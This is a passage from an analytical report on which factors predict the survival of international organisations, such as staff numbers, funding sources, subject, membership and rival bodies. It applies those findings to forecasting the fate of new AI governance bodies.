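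Debre and Dijkstra anticipated this objection and checked staff numbers in one older edition of the Yearbook for each decade since the 1950s. Most bodies stayed on the same side of 50 staff throughout. Only two lost staff. Six grew from small to large, and only two of those went far beyond 50.

This is a good answer for bodies with a continuous record, but it can't settle the question for those with no record, many of which failed. It is also hard to apply to a new body because, according to the paper, some organisations had a small secretariat for a brief start-up period and then grew quickly. A body with twenty employees in its second year may therefore be permanently small, or it may be a large one that is still hiring.

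### Do governments staff only what they already value?

Even with perfect records, a link between secretariat size and survival would not show that staff keep a body alive. Governments that value an organisation are likely both to pay for a large secretariat and to keep the organisation going, so staff size would predict survival even if the staff had no effect on it.

Debre and Dijkstra accept that staff size may be a sign of how much members have invested, and say they set out to establish a relationship, not its cause. Their model includes members' wealth, power and voting at the UN, but none of these measures how much governments care about a particular organisation.

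Staff have helped some organizations survive. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency's officials campaigned for other governments to give more, and it kept working. Staff at the International Monetary Fund, which many observers had thought outdated, helped find it a new role after the 2008 financial crisis.

These examples show that officials can make a difference, but all of them come from organisations that survived. The International Refugee Organization's very large staff did not save it. A large secretariat might also protect a body without any effort by its officials, if governments hesitate to dismantle something that took years to build. Debre and Dijkstra think this helped NATO after the Cold War.

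### Autonomy and the host city

Gray looked at the quality and independence of the secretariat instead of its size. She argued that an organisation needs capable staff and the freedom to use them, and tested whether the economic bodies in her study were more likely to be active when they had both.

For independence, she used a scale of "implemented autonomy" that the political scientist Yoram Haftel had developed. It describes what a secretariat does in practice:

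- 0: there are no institutions above the member states.
- 1: they exist in name only.
- 2: they gather information and advise.
- 3: they can amend proposals.
- 4: they can veto proposals.
- 5: they are the main decision-makers.

The Economic Community of West African States scores only 2, despite its large formal powers, while the European Union scores 4.

Gray had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the appeal of the host city instead. The US State Department pays its diplomats a bonus for working in difficult places, from nothing in Brussels to 25% of salary in Jakarta and 50% in Freetown. The organisations do not pay this bonus, but Gray used it as a sign of how hard it would be to attract good people to each city. She compared each city with other headquarters in its region.

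#### CARICOM in Georgetown

The members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, to recognise Prime Minister Forbes Burnham's part in founding the organisation. In 1960 Guyana's income per person was not far below that of Barbados, so the choice was not obviously bad. But by the time Gray wrote, before the oil boom, Guyana was the second-poorest country in the western hemisphere, and Georgetown had a high rate of violent crime. In 2007 the State Department's bonus there was 25%, well above the average for the cities in Gray's study.

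A report that CARICOM commissioned in 2012 found that the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts. It could recruit junior staff, but they tended to leave once the job had improved their CVs. Its top officials were committed but older, many of them past retirement age, and few people were ready to replace them. Gray concludes that the secretariat's location gradually created a staffing problem that the founders could not have foreseen.

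#### What Gray found

Organisations in less attractive cities were more likely to be dormant. In the model that includes both factors, the coefficient for hardship pay is 1.67, so a one-unit rise on Gray's scale multiplies the odds of being dormant instead of active by about five (95% range roughly 1.5 to 19). Georgetown's average is about one unit. At that level, with everything else held constant, the model predicts that a body is about as likely to be dormant as active.

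Bodies with more autonomous secretariats were less likely to be dormant or dead. The size of the estimated effect is hard to believe, since each extra point on the autonomy scale would cut the odds of dormancy by about 95% and the odds of death by 99.9%. The direction of the effect is also less certain for dormancy than for death, because autonomy made no clear difference when Gray compared dormant bodies with all others.

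Gray considers the objection that governments put an organisation in a bad location, or deny it independence, because they expect it to fail. She replies that governments would be unlikely to rent offices and hire staff for a body they expected to fail, especially repeatedly. She also controls for how similarly members vote at the UN, since governments that disagree might design a weaker body. Her results were similar when she replaced hardship pay with flight connections, and when she controlled for differences between regions.

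These checks make deliberate sabotage a less likely explanation, but other problems remain. A secretariat can amend or veto proposals only if governments keep making them, so a high autonomy score is partly evidence that the body is already active. Hardship pay may also reflect wider trouble in the host country. For example, a civil war makes a city unattractive and disrupts trade, and Gray uses trade to decide whether a body is dormant. Her measure of conflict doesn't account for civil wars because it covers only disputes between states.

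### Independence and performance

Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* examines how well organisations perform, not whether they survive. It covers 53 institutions that the British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish or Danish government had assessed. Seven are not intergovernmental, but the results hold without them. The governments judged whether each institution met its goals, used money well and responded to the people it dealt with.

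Lall then measured independence twice, from the written rules and from actual practice. Both measures cover whether staff propose policies, draft the budget and set the agenda for members' meetings, whether members decide by majority, and whether money comes from sources other than governments. To measure practice, Lall surveyed the heads of the institutions and checked their accounts.

The measures of independence on paper and in practice often differed, with a correlation of only 0.35. Independence in practice went with better performance in five of six tests, while independence on paper did not clearly do so in any. The number of staff did not clearly go with better performance either, once Lall had accounted for independence in practice.

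Two UN food agencies illustrate this best. The World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) each have about 4,000 full-time staff and rules that give the secretariat considerable freedom, but the World Food Programme had one of the highest ratings and the FAO one of the lowest. At the World Food Programme, staff write the plans and budget, and governments mostly approve them. At the FAO, committees of government delegates propose the main policies. Members almost always decide by consensus, even where the rules call for a vote.

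Good performance may lead to independence, rather than the reverse, if successful organisations earn more freedom. To check this, Lall looked at how technical each institution's work was, on the theory that governments find it harder to interfere in work they don't fully understand. Institutions with more technical work had more independence, and the independence that Lall could attribute to technical complexity was still associated with better performance. But the method works only if technical work has no other effect on performance, which Lall acknowledges is impossible to verify. For example, expert staff might well do better work however much freedom they have.

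*Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) extends the argument to 54 institutions and traces independence to an organisation's daily operations, especially partnerships with outside groups and tasks that governments find hard to monitor. If that is right, the founding treaty will reveal little about how independent a new secretariat will become, and it may take years to find out.

### What a forecaster can use in the first three years

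A large secretariat can help predict survival even if staff don't cause it, because governments may pay for one only when they value the organisation. Size is weaker evidence when one country pays for most of the staff, because it then shows only that country's commitment. Because staff may not cause survival, it would be a mistake to advise governments to hire 50 people in the hope of matching the survival rate of bodies that already have that many.

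Nobody appears to have tested how well staffing in the first three years predicts a body's later fate. The available research supports some early signs better than others:

| Early sign | Evidence |
|---|---|
| More than 50 permanent staff in post | Good evidence of a lower risk of death, but from staff numbers recorded late in a body's life |
| An attractive host city | Moderate evidence of a lower risk of dormancy, from economic bodies only |
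| Staff who draft the agenda and budget | Moderate evidence of better performance, none on survival |
| Few vacant posts | Individual cases such as CARICOM |
| Own staff instead of secondees | An argument, but no test |
| A head in office | No test |
| A signed host agreement | No test |

The number of permanent staff in post is the most useful of these, but it is more informative when high than when low. A body that passes 50 staff in its third year has probably joined the safer group, since few later drop below that number. A body with 15 may still be growing, so a forecaster should also check how many posts members have approved and whether the secretariat is filling them. Approved posts that stay empty for years would be a worse sign than a small but fully staffed secretariat.

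Secondees work in the secretariat but remain employed by the government or other organisation that lent them. Debre and Dijkstra did not count temporary contract staff and consultants because they have less at stake in the organisation's survival. The same reasoning applies to secondees, who usually have a job to return to and whose employer can call them back. A secretariat of 60 that includes 50 secondees should therefore not count as large when predicting survival.

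A host agreement settles an organisation's legal status and its staff's privileges in the host country. Signing one and appointing a head are better evidence that a body is starting work than that it will last, since most bodies that operate at all will do both, including many that later die. A long delay in either is more informative, because it suggests that members can't agree on a candidate or that the host is giving the body little priority.

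A body can show any of these signs and still be dormant. The Arab Maghreb Union is dormant, yet Dijkstra and Debre list it with 50 staff, enough for them to class it as large.

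## What do budgets and sources of money reveal?

A new body's first budgets show whether governments are paying for what they agreed to create, but nobody appears to have measured how well those budgets predict survival. Research on who controls the money is better, and suggests that donors who restrict how an organisation spends their contributions gain control but make it somewhat less efficient.

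### Where the money comes from

Members of a formal organisation usually owe assessed contributions, which Daugirdas (2021) describes as membership dues set by an agreed formula. The United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget for 2026 and China 20%, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). Members decide together how to spend this money, but a large payer can still gain influence by paying late or not at all.

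Governments and private foundations can also make voluntary contributions. Core contributions go into the general budget, while earmarked ones are for a purpose the donor chooses, such as a single country or project. Daugirdas notes that few formal rules govern voluntary money. *Financing the United Nations* (2017) argues that how donors give affects the authority of UN governing bodies. If most of an agency's money is earmarked, the members who vote on its budget control only the rest.

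Earmarked funding is now normal in much of the UN. Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* puts the earmarked share of UN development and humanitarian aid at roughly 81% in 2023. *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations* (2017) calls the move to earmarked funding a dramatic shift for a system long associated with mandatory dues.

Some bodies have other income. A host government may provide a building or pay the running costs, which helps a new body open before other members have paid. The World Intellectual Property Organization earns most of its income from fees for international patent and trademark applications. Development banks raise capital by selling shares to their members, then borrow against it and lend at interest.

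| Source | Who gains control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | The members together | A large payer can withhold its dues |
| Voluntary core money | The members and the secretariat | Donors can stop giving at any time |
| Earmarked money | The donor | The body may neglect work that no donor wants |
| Host-country support | The host government | Other members may leave the host to pay |
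| Fees | The secretariat and the members | Income depends on demand for the service |
| Capital | The largest shareholders, where votes follow shares | It suits lenders, not most other bodies |

Many organisations combine several sources of money. Goetz and Patz argue that more varied funding changes how organisations budget and who has influence over them. Each new donor may want a say, so an extra source does not always make a secretariat freer.

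### The cost of earmarking

The most detailed evidence comes from development lenders. In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) examined 7,571 projects that five organisations approved between 1990 and 2020, including 6,246 from the World Bank. The researchers expected earmarked projects to do worse because staff have to spend more time on reports and donor relations, and have less freedom to adapt when conditions change.

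Evaluators rated how well each organisation had done its part, on a scale from 1 to 6. After allowing for differences between countries, sectors and years, World Bank projects with at least some earmarked money scored about 0.07 points lower than those without any, a very small difference. Ratings of whether projects achieved their objectives showed no clear difference.

Earmarking had a larger effect on cost than on performance. Among 3,093 World Bank projects, earmarked ones cost about 1.5 times as much per year to supervise. The bank may have prevented some of the damage to performance by assigning more staff time to these projects. Heinzel and colleagues raise this possibility for its investment loans.

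Donors may also earmark money for favourite projects that would have gone badly anyway. To allow for this, the researchers used the fact that earmarking is more common for some types of loan than others. The estimated loss of performance rose to 0.47 points, about seven times the estimate from the simpler comparison. But the same method implies that earmarked projects cost about 21 times as much to supervise, which is hard to believe, and that estimate was only marginally significant, so the simpler comparison is probably the better guide.

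The results for the other four lenders are mixed. Earmarked projects scored 0.39 points lower at the African Development Bank, but the differences at the Asian and Caribbean banks were too uncertain to interpret. Earmarked projects scored slightly higher at the International Fund for Agricultural Development, though the difference could be due to chance.

Earmarking may also reduce the share of a secretariat's staff who are permanent. Across 15 UN agencies, more voluntary money was associated with more staff, but agencies that came to depend more heavily on it had a smaller share of permanent staff in the following years. This matters for forecasts because temporary staff don't count towards the large secretariat that predicts survival.

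Earmarked money is not a bad sign in itself. In the aid organisations that Heinzel and colleagues describe, core funding stayed largely stable after 1990 while earmarked funding grew, so the earmarked money was mostly extra. A fall in the amount of core funding is more worrying than a rise in the earmarked share.

### Do larger budgets help a body survive?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left budgets out of her study of 561 organisations because comparing nineteenth-century budgets with modern ones would mean little. Finance ministries have little reason to close an inexpensive organisation, and she asked whether a limited budget might let some survive "under the radar" rather than assuming that more money would help.

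Money matters in some cases. She notes that some organisations fade away after governments stop contributing funds or staff. But that doesn't show how many underfunded bodies survive, or whether lack of money caused the others to fade. As with staff numbers, governments losing interest could explain both the lack of money and the body's end.

The main study of staff size did not fill this gap. It included changes in members' GDP, which show what governments could afford but not what they paid. CORDIS's *Who gets to live forever?*, the European Union's summary of the research project behind that study, describes new data on the staff of 150 organisations but mentions no equivalent data on budgets.

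A researcher could avoid much of the difficulty of comparing finances across centuries by using ratios, such as the share of dues that members have paid by the end of each year. That share means much the same in 1890 as in 2020, whatever the currency. Annual accounts would often be enough to calculate it, though defunct bodies may have left few.

There also seems to be no count of how many organisations are shrinking. Debre and Dijkstra (2023), in *Are international organisations in decline?*, reviewed a wide range of indicators and found limited absolute decline since 1945. They found more signs of relative decline, as mentions of international organisations in governments' UN General Assembly speeches peaked in 1996. *Paying for Multilateralism Amid Global Shocks* reports that UN staff numbers rose from around 100,000 in 2014 to 133,000 in 2023.

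Those figures predate the recent cuts. In *Second Attempt at America First* (2026), Dijkstra expects many organisations to downsize and some to merge, but also expects international organisations to remain relevant.

### The UN's shortage of cash

The UN's income was already falling before the United States cut its support in 2025. Devex's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* reports that the UN system received $68.3 billion in 2024, down from $69.6 billion in 2023, the second yearly fall in a row.

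Unpaid dues have made the shortage worse. Members owed a record $1.5 billion to the UN's regular budget at the start of 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *В ООН оценили задолженность стран-членов в бюджет на начало 2026 года* (2026), a Russian news report that cites a UN official. According to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026), India told the UN's budget committee in October that unpaid contributions to the regular budget stood at $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and that one country owed more than 90% of the arrears.

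The improvement depended on the United States, which paid $725 million towards the regular budget in September. Without that payment, the October figure would presumably have been about $2.2 billion, higher than the year before. The United States still owed more than $4 billion across the regular and peacekeeping budgets.

An old accounting rule made the UN's money problems worse. Suppose the UN budgeted $100, received $80 and spent all of it. The rule treated the missing $20 as unspent money and credited it to members, including those that had not paid, so the UN could collect $20 less in a later year. Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reports that the General Assembly changed the rule in June 2026.

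The change is a four-year trial. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) quotes the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, as saying that the old rule would have cost the regular budget $420 million in January 2027, about an eighth of a year's budget. He also warned in July that the UN had no cash for the regular budget beyond August.

Cuts have followed across the system. The figures below come from Navarro's *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026), and MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations. The last three rows are plans or projections the agencies made in 2025.

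| Organisation | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget, 2026 | Down about 7% to $3.45 billion, with some 2,900 posts abolished | Navarro |
| UN peacekeeping, from July 2026 | Down 10% to $5.1 billion | Navarro |
| UN refugee agency, 2025 | $1.3 billion less than in 2024, with 30% fewer staff | Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation |
| World Health Organization, 2026–27 | Down 21% to $4.2 billion | MOPAN |
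| UN Development Programme, next budget cycle | Core budget down 33% | MOPAN |
| UNICEF, 2026–29 | Income down at least 20% | MOPAN |

More cuts are likely. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General has proposed cutting the regular budget for 2027 by 1.2% from its 2026 level and abolishing or downgrading more posts.

A new body that draws on the UN's regular budget can therefore lose posts because of a dispute between the UN and its largest payer, even if every government supports the body's work. Voluntary money may not be safer. Core contributions to the UN system fell by 27% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to the foundation. The Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) adds that shrinking funds put organisations under more pressure to please their remaining donors.

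The UN has so far responded to unpaid contributions by shrinking rather than closing. These arrears are a sign that it will produce less, but they are little help in estimating how long a small organisation could survive the same shortage, because a young body has fewer programmes to cut and fewer governments that would regret losing it.

### Reading a new body's first five budgets

Organisations tend to publicise the budget that members approve, but the money they receive is more informative. The example below is invented, with amounts in millions of dollars:

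| Year | Approved budget | Money received | Received from the largest payer | Share of budget received | Largest payer's share of receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 95% | 50% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 85% | 55% |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 76% | 64% |
| 4 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 65% | 73% |
| 5 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 54% | 80% |

The approved budget more than doubles in five years, but receipts rise by only 29% and begin to fall after the third year. Payments from members other than the largest payer drop from $1.9 million to $1.0 million. If that member left after the fifth year, the body could afford about six staff at $150,000 each, with almost nothing left for its work.

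The gap between what governments promise and what they pay is the most useful warning sign here, because it shows whether they will give the body money. It is best to measure this gap at the end of the financial year, since many governments that pay late do eventually pay. By early July 2026, only 119 of the UN's 193 members had paid their regular dues for the year, and The Hitavada lists China among those that still owed money.

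Arrears that grow for several years are more serious than a single late payment. It also matters who owes them. If thirty small members each owe a little, the body may carry on, though so many missed payments could mean most members have lost interest. If one member owes nearly all the arrears, as at the UN, the body's prospects depend on that government's politics.

Many intergovernmental bodies depend on a few funders, so that alone is not much of a warning. The top 15 donors provided over 86% of contributions to the 21 institutions covered in *Paying for Multilateralism Amid Global Shocks*. Relying on a single funder for most of the money is riskier, especially if other members are paying less each year. For example, the International Refugee Organization closed once its main funder, the United States, wanted it to end.

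A host government may reasonably pay most of the costs in the first year or two, before other members have ratified. The invented example is concerning because the largest payer's share keeps rising when it should be falling.

The lack of a multi-year budget is a weaker sign. A body that knows its income for three years can offer longer contracts and plan larger projects, but the UN, which has operated since 1945, budgets one year at a time. The World Health Organization plans two years ahead and still had to cut its budget by a fifth. Signed commitments to fund a body for several years would be better evidence than an unfunded multi-year budget.

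Nobody has tested whether these signs predict what happens to new bodies, so they don't justify a precise change to the estimated risk of death. They are probably more useful for predicting dormancy than death, since a body that can still afford an office may not be able to afford inspections, loans or much research.

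## Do subject, membership and rivals make a difference?

Technical and scientific bodies have ended at about 60% of the rate of economic ones. Security bodies have been the most likely to end without a successor, apart from a few international courts. Bodies with many members tend to last longer, partly because those that last have more time to recruit. Rivals seem to do less harm than one might expect. For a new artificial intelligence body, the estimated chance of ending without a successor within twenty years can vary from about 5% to 17% depending on the choice of subject alone.

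### Subject

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni classified each body by the main purpose in its founding documents. She then estimated how the hazard rate for each subject compares with the rate for economic bodies, holding region, membership and breadth of remit constant. She did this once for endings of every kind and once for only those bodies that expired, faded away or were dissolved by their members. Her coefficients convert into these hazard ratios, with 95% ranges in brackets:

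| Subject | Any ending | Ended without a successor or merger |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 0.44 (0.17–1.16) | 0.55 (0.12–2.56) |
| Technical or scientific | 0.60 (0.38–0.96) | 0.47 (0.25–0.90) |
| Social, such as health or education | 0.73 (0.51–1.05) | 0.51 (0.31–0.84) |
| Economic | 1 | 1 |
| Security | 1.30 (0.79–2.12) | 1.79 (1.02–3.14) |
| Judicial | 1.78 (0.53–6.04) | 2.50 (0.55–11.5) |

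The ranges for courts and general-purpose bodies are too wide to be of use.

The gap between technical and security bodies is wider in the last column because the two types tend to end in different ways. When a threat disappears, members of an alliance may no longer want to cooperate, so they dissolve it or let it lapse. Governments still need common technical standards after they close the organisation that wrote them, so they usually hand the work to another organisation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also suggests that technical bodies last because their work is useful and rarely causes political conflict.

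She concludes that a broad remit also helps a body survive, but her results on this are contradictory. General-purpose bodies have a low hazard ratio, yet bodies with a narrow or medium range of tasks have lower ratios (0.58 and 0.44) than those with a broad range. Nearly all general-purpose bodies have a broad range, so the model can't easily separate the two effects. Debre and Dijkstra found that bodies with a specific task became more likely to die as they aged, but the result was statistically clear in only one of their seven models.

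### Number of members

In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model, each additional member lowers the hazard rate by about 3%, so ten more members give a hazard ratio of 0.73. This estimate shouldn't be applied to the number of states that sign a founding agreement, because she counted members at the end of a body's life, or in 2015 if it still existed. She warns that successful bodies attract members and failing ones lose them.

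Fourteen bodies that survived the First World War were still operating in 2015, and their average membership had grown from 18 in 1914 to 125. By her estimate, 107 extra members would cut the hazard rate by 97%, but these bodies had already survived two world wars before most of those members joined.

Studies that measure membership earlier have mixed results. Reinsberg (2024), in *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*, counted members at founding and still found larger bodies more likely to survive, but Debre and Dijkstra counted members every year and found no clear effect on the risk of death. A large founding membership is therefore a mildly good sign, but there is no reliable figure for how much it helps.

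A varied membership could help a body survive because a crisis in one region leaves members elsewhere with reasons to continue. But it can also make agreement harder. Debre and Dijkstra found that bodies whose members voted less alike at the UN were more likely to be replaced by a new organisation, perhaps because governments found it easier to start again than to reform.

### Global and regional bodies

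Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports that European bodies were seven times as likely to end as global ones. But in the same model, bodies that restrict membership by geography had a hazard ratio of 0.05 against bodies open to all states. Regional bodies usually have such a restriction, so both ratios apply to a typical European body. Their product is 0.37, so such a body would be less likely to end than an open global body with the same number of members.

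The coefficients point in opposite directions because region and membership rule overlap so much. Of the 110 global bodies, 94 were open to all states, while 119 of the 121 bodies that spanned several regions without being global were restricted. With so few exceptions, the model can't reliably separate the effect of region on the risk from that of the membership rule.

The raw shares are easier to use. By 2015, 28% of global bodies had ended, compared with 41% of regional ones. These shares don't adjust for age or size, so they can't show that global reach itself protects a body. They still suggest that a forecaster should expect a regional body to be somewhat less durable than a global one, but not seven times less.

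### The First World War

The First World War allows a simpler comparison, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recorded the features of 47 bodies as they were in 1914, before anyone knew which would survive. She counted a body as a casualty if it ended during the war or in the decade after the peace settlement.

| Kind of body in 1914 | Number | Ended by 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 19 | 2 (11%) |
| Social | 12 | 4 (33%) |
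| Economic | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Security | 2 | 2 (100%) |
| Global | 25 | 4 (16%) |
| European | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| Open to all states | 24 | 4 (17%) |
| Restricted membership | 23 | 12 (52%) |

The survivors had 14 members on average, twice as many as the bodies that ended. She used membership as of 1914, so the difference can't be a result of surviving the war. The groups are small, though, and the features still overlap. The fighting was also concentrated in Europe, so the war was a harder test for European bodies than for the rest.

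Some bodies with technical subjects still went dormant. An international secretariat for standardising the names of drugs, founded in 1902, had only nine member states when the First World War began. Travel became difficult, funding fell and its work soon stopped. Governments resumed the work between the wars, and the World Health Organization eventually took it over.

The conference on the technical unification of railways, founded in 1882, set common standards so that trains could cross borders. But armies also moved by rail, and France and Germany fought for control of the conference. It was practically deadlocked after 1914 and dissolved in 1938. Its subject was technical, but the First World War had given its standards military importance.

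### When members leave

States rarely withdraw from international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or fewer than four a year across all formal organisations. By some estimates, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. About half of the states that do leave later return.

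*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an early version of a study by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, reports that 16% of withdrawals were later followed by the death of the organisation. Of all the organisations in the data, 24% died (130 of 532), and only 12 of those deaths followed a withdrawal. The comparison is rough, because one organisation can lose several members, but it gives no sign that a typical withdrawal is dangerous.

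The early version also found that an organisation's risk of death was about three times higher when a third of its members left. The published version did not find a strong link between group exits and death. Large exits are rare, and sometimes they are how members close an organisation. Turkey, Pakistan and Iran announced in 1979 that they would leave the Central Treaty Organization, a military alliance, and it ended that year.

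In other cases, several members left well before the body ended. Seven members left the Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization between 1972 and 1978 as political disagreements and financial problems grew, and it ended in 1985. Several departures in a few years are a reasonable warning sign for a new body, but the evidence doesn't justify tripling its estimated risk.

#### Powerful members

The early version also looked at withdrawals by the largest economy in each region, such as Brazil in South America. There were such withdrawals in 39 organisation-years. None of the organisations affected died in the same year, and only two died later. The statistical model therefore estimates that such a withdrawal cuts the risk of death by about 100%, but there are far too few cases to support that conclusion.

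The United States left eleven organisations before 2015. None of them ceased to exist, and it rejoined five. It left UNESCO in the 1980s and returned in 2003, partly because the agency had cut its budget and changed how it hired staff, and partly because Washington wanted international support for the Iraq war. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that an exit alone rarely leads to deep change.

Many of the organisations that powerful states left, including UNESCO and the International Labour Organization, were large and well established, and might have survived any member's departure. Smaller bodies may be more vulnerable, especially if the state that leaves dominates their subject. Australia produced about 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, when it left the International Bauxite Association in 1992. The association lost funding and direction, other members left, and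 it later dissolved.

Which countries join could matter for an AI body, because a few countries have most of the leading AI companies and computing power. But the research covers states that joined and then left, so it can't show how well a body does if one of these countries never joins.

### The American exits of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) counts 35 outside the UN and 31 within it, and describes them as wasteful, ineffective or contrary to American interests.

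The United States is leaving fewer intergovernmental organisations than the figure of 66 suggests. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes a UN department, several UN funds and informal groups such as the Freedom Online Coalition. For UN bodies, "withdrawal" means the United States will stop taking part or stop paying, as far as the law allows. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say only a handful of the 66 are among the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the country belongs to. One of that handful is the International Tropical Timber Organization.

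There appears to be no systematic count of what has happened to the 66 since. It is also too early to judge whether they will survive. Most organisations require six months to a year of notice before a member leaves, so some exits may not take effect until 2027. If a body falls into disuse now, researchers using the ten-year rule won't record its death until the late 2030s.

IDDRI, a French policy institute, estimates that the organisations the United States announced it would leave between January 2025 and January 2026 received only 4% of what it gave international organisations in 2023. But IDDRI also reports that total US funding for international organisations has fallen sharply since then, and in 2026 could be a quarter of its 2024 level. An organisation can therefore lose far more from a cut in US funding than from a US withdrawal.

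The American cuts have been uneven. Kenny and Collinson (2026) found in *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* that the Great Lakes Fisheries Commission, which controls parasitic lampreys, received about as much American money as usual in the 2025 financial year, while many other little-known bodies did not. Romero and Patrick (2026) also describe a mixed record in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*, with differences by subject and institution. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, notes that the government's review found a large majority of international organisations to be in line with American interests.

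American payments are therefore a better sign of support for a new body than American membership alone. The exits also show that one government can reverse its position on dozens of bodies at once, so a forecaster who treats their losses as independent will underestimate the chance that several run short of money in the same year.

### Competition from similar bodies

Organisations that do similar work may compete for the same money, experts and political attention. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that this competition might explain the deaths of organisations in the calmer years since the Cold War, but she did not test the idea.

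Debre and Dijkstra found no clear link between how crowded a field was and a body's risk of death. They found weak evidence that crowding made replacement more likely. In one model, when a field had twice as many bodies, the risk of replacement was about a third higher, but this result was not clear in their other full models.

Reinsberg found that bodies similar to others were more likely to survive. He scored each body by its average overlap with all other existing bodies, based on nine subjects, such as health and trade, and eight tasks, such as monitoring and setting standards. For example, if one body works on trade and finance and another works only on trade, their subjects have a similarity of about 0.71, where 1 means identical. If one both monitors and sets standards while the other only monitors, their tasks have the same similarity. Multiplying the two similarities gives an overlap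 of 0.5.

Among the 534 bodies in the Correlates of War data, the predicted chance of surviving to the end of the study rose from 57.5% for those with the least overlap at founding to 89.7% for those with the most. The 95% ranges were wide, at 41–74% and 81–99%.

The link was clear only when the overlapping bodies shared some members and many of the most powerful states belonged to both. Reinsberg counts the G7 countries, China and Russia as the most powerful. He argues that these governments like having several places to pursue the same issue, so they can choose the one most likely to give them the result they want. This gives them a reason to keep an organisation going even if another does similar work.

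#### Why the results differ

Debre and Dijkstra count the bodies in a field, whether or not they do the same work, while Reinsberg measures how similar a body's work is to that of others. He averages across several hundred bodies, so one very close rival hardly changes a body's score. A high score may mainly show that a body does common tasks in popular subjects, which governments may value anyway. Reinsberg accounts for differences between subjects but says his tests do not establish cause.

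The samples differ too. Reinsberg used all 534 bodies, of which 139 had not survived, while Debre and Dijkstra used 150, of which 36 had died. A real effect can easily go undetected in a smaller sample. Debre and Dijkstra also accounted for the size of each secretariat, while Reinsberg accounted only for whether it was independent.

Crowding may therefore do little harm, and similarity to other bodies may help. Neither result rules out damage from a single strong competitor. Competition from UNESCO helped to end the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, but one such case would barely change an average across hundreds of organisations.

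Reinsberg used Gray's data to test whether overlap makes regional economic organisations more likely to become zombies. Of the 43 organisations in this test, 35 (81%) had been zombies in at least one year. Overlap made organisations more likely to become zombies where few powerful states were involved, and less likely where many were. A new body that duplicates existing work without much support from powerful states could therefore survive but achieve little.

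### Which subject does an AI body belong to?

No subject in these datasets is called artificial intelligence, so a forecaster has to choose a reference class from what a body does:

- A body that develops common tests or technical standards for AI systems is closest to the technical class.
- One that promotes investment in AI or trade in AI services is closest to the economic class.
- One that checks whether governments obey limits on military AI is closest to the security class, which includes disarmament organisations.

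The table below applies each subject's hazard ratio to the general death rates, about 8% within ten years and 20% within twenty. For simplicity, it assumes that economic bodies have these average rates. The chance of ending without a successor or merger is about half as large.

| Subject | Any ending, 10 years | Any ending, 20 years | No successor or merger, 10 years | No successor or merger, 20 years |
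|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 5% | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Economic | 8% | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| Security | 10% | 25% | 7% | 17% |

The rate is 5% for technical bodies (range 3% to 9%) and 17% for security bodies (range 10% to 28%). These ranges nearly meet, so the true difference may be small. All the figures are probably a little low, because technical and social bodies pull the general average below the rate for economic bodies.

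Placing an AI body in the technical class because AI is a technology could make the forecast too optimistic. Many of the long-lived technical bodies deal with matters that seldom cause strong political disagreements between governments, such as postal rates or weights and measures. AI has military and commercial uses that could divide governments. A body that writes testing standards might start out like the postal union and later face the same problem as the railway conference.

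A forecaster who is unsure which class a body belongs to can take a weighted average of the class rates. Suppose a body's founding text is mostly about standards and partly about economic work, and there is a small chance that security will come to dominate. Weights of 60% technical, 25% economic and 15% security would give an 8% chance that the body ends without a successor or merger within twenty years. The weights are a judgement, so the forecaster should state them and revise them as the body's work becomes clear.

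## How do bodies without a founding treaty fare?

Informal bodies, which governments set up without a binding treaty, seem to end about as often as treaty-based ones. Emanations, which existing organisations create, have ended more often, though the evidence comes from the years around the collapse of the Soviet Union. Most of the new AI bodies belong to one of these groups or are similar to one. By December 2026, the OECD had absorbed one of them, two were active, and it was too early to judge two others.

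### Informal bodies

Informal bodies were rare until the 1960s. Roger and Rowan (2023), in *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, list 260 founded since 1925 and find that the number of informal bodies began to catch up with the number of formal organisations in the early 1970s. Vabulas and Snidal, who exclude any body with a secretariat, list 149 and see the fastest growth from the 1980s onwards. They attribute part of that growth to better electronic communications, which made it easier for governments to coordinate without a permanent office.

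Vabulas and Snidal also recorded what had become of their 149 bodies by 2017:

| Fate | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still informal | 94 | 63% |
| Gained a permanent secretariat | 21 | 14% |
| Gained a treaty | 4 | 3% |
| Gained both | 11 | 7% |
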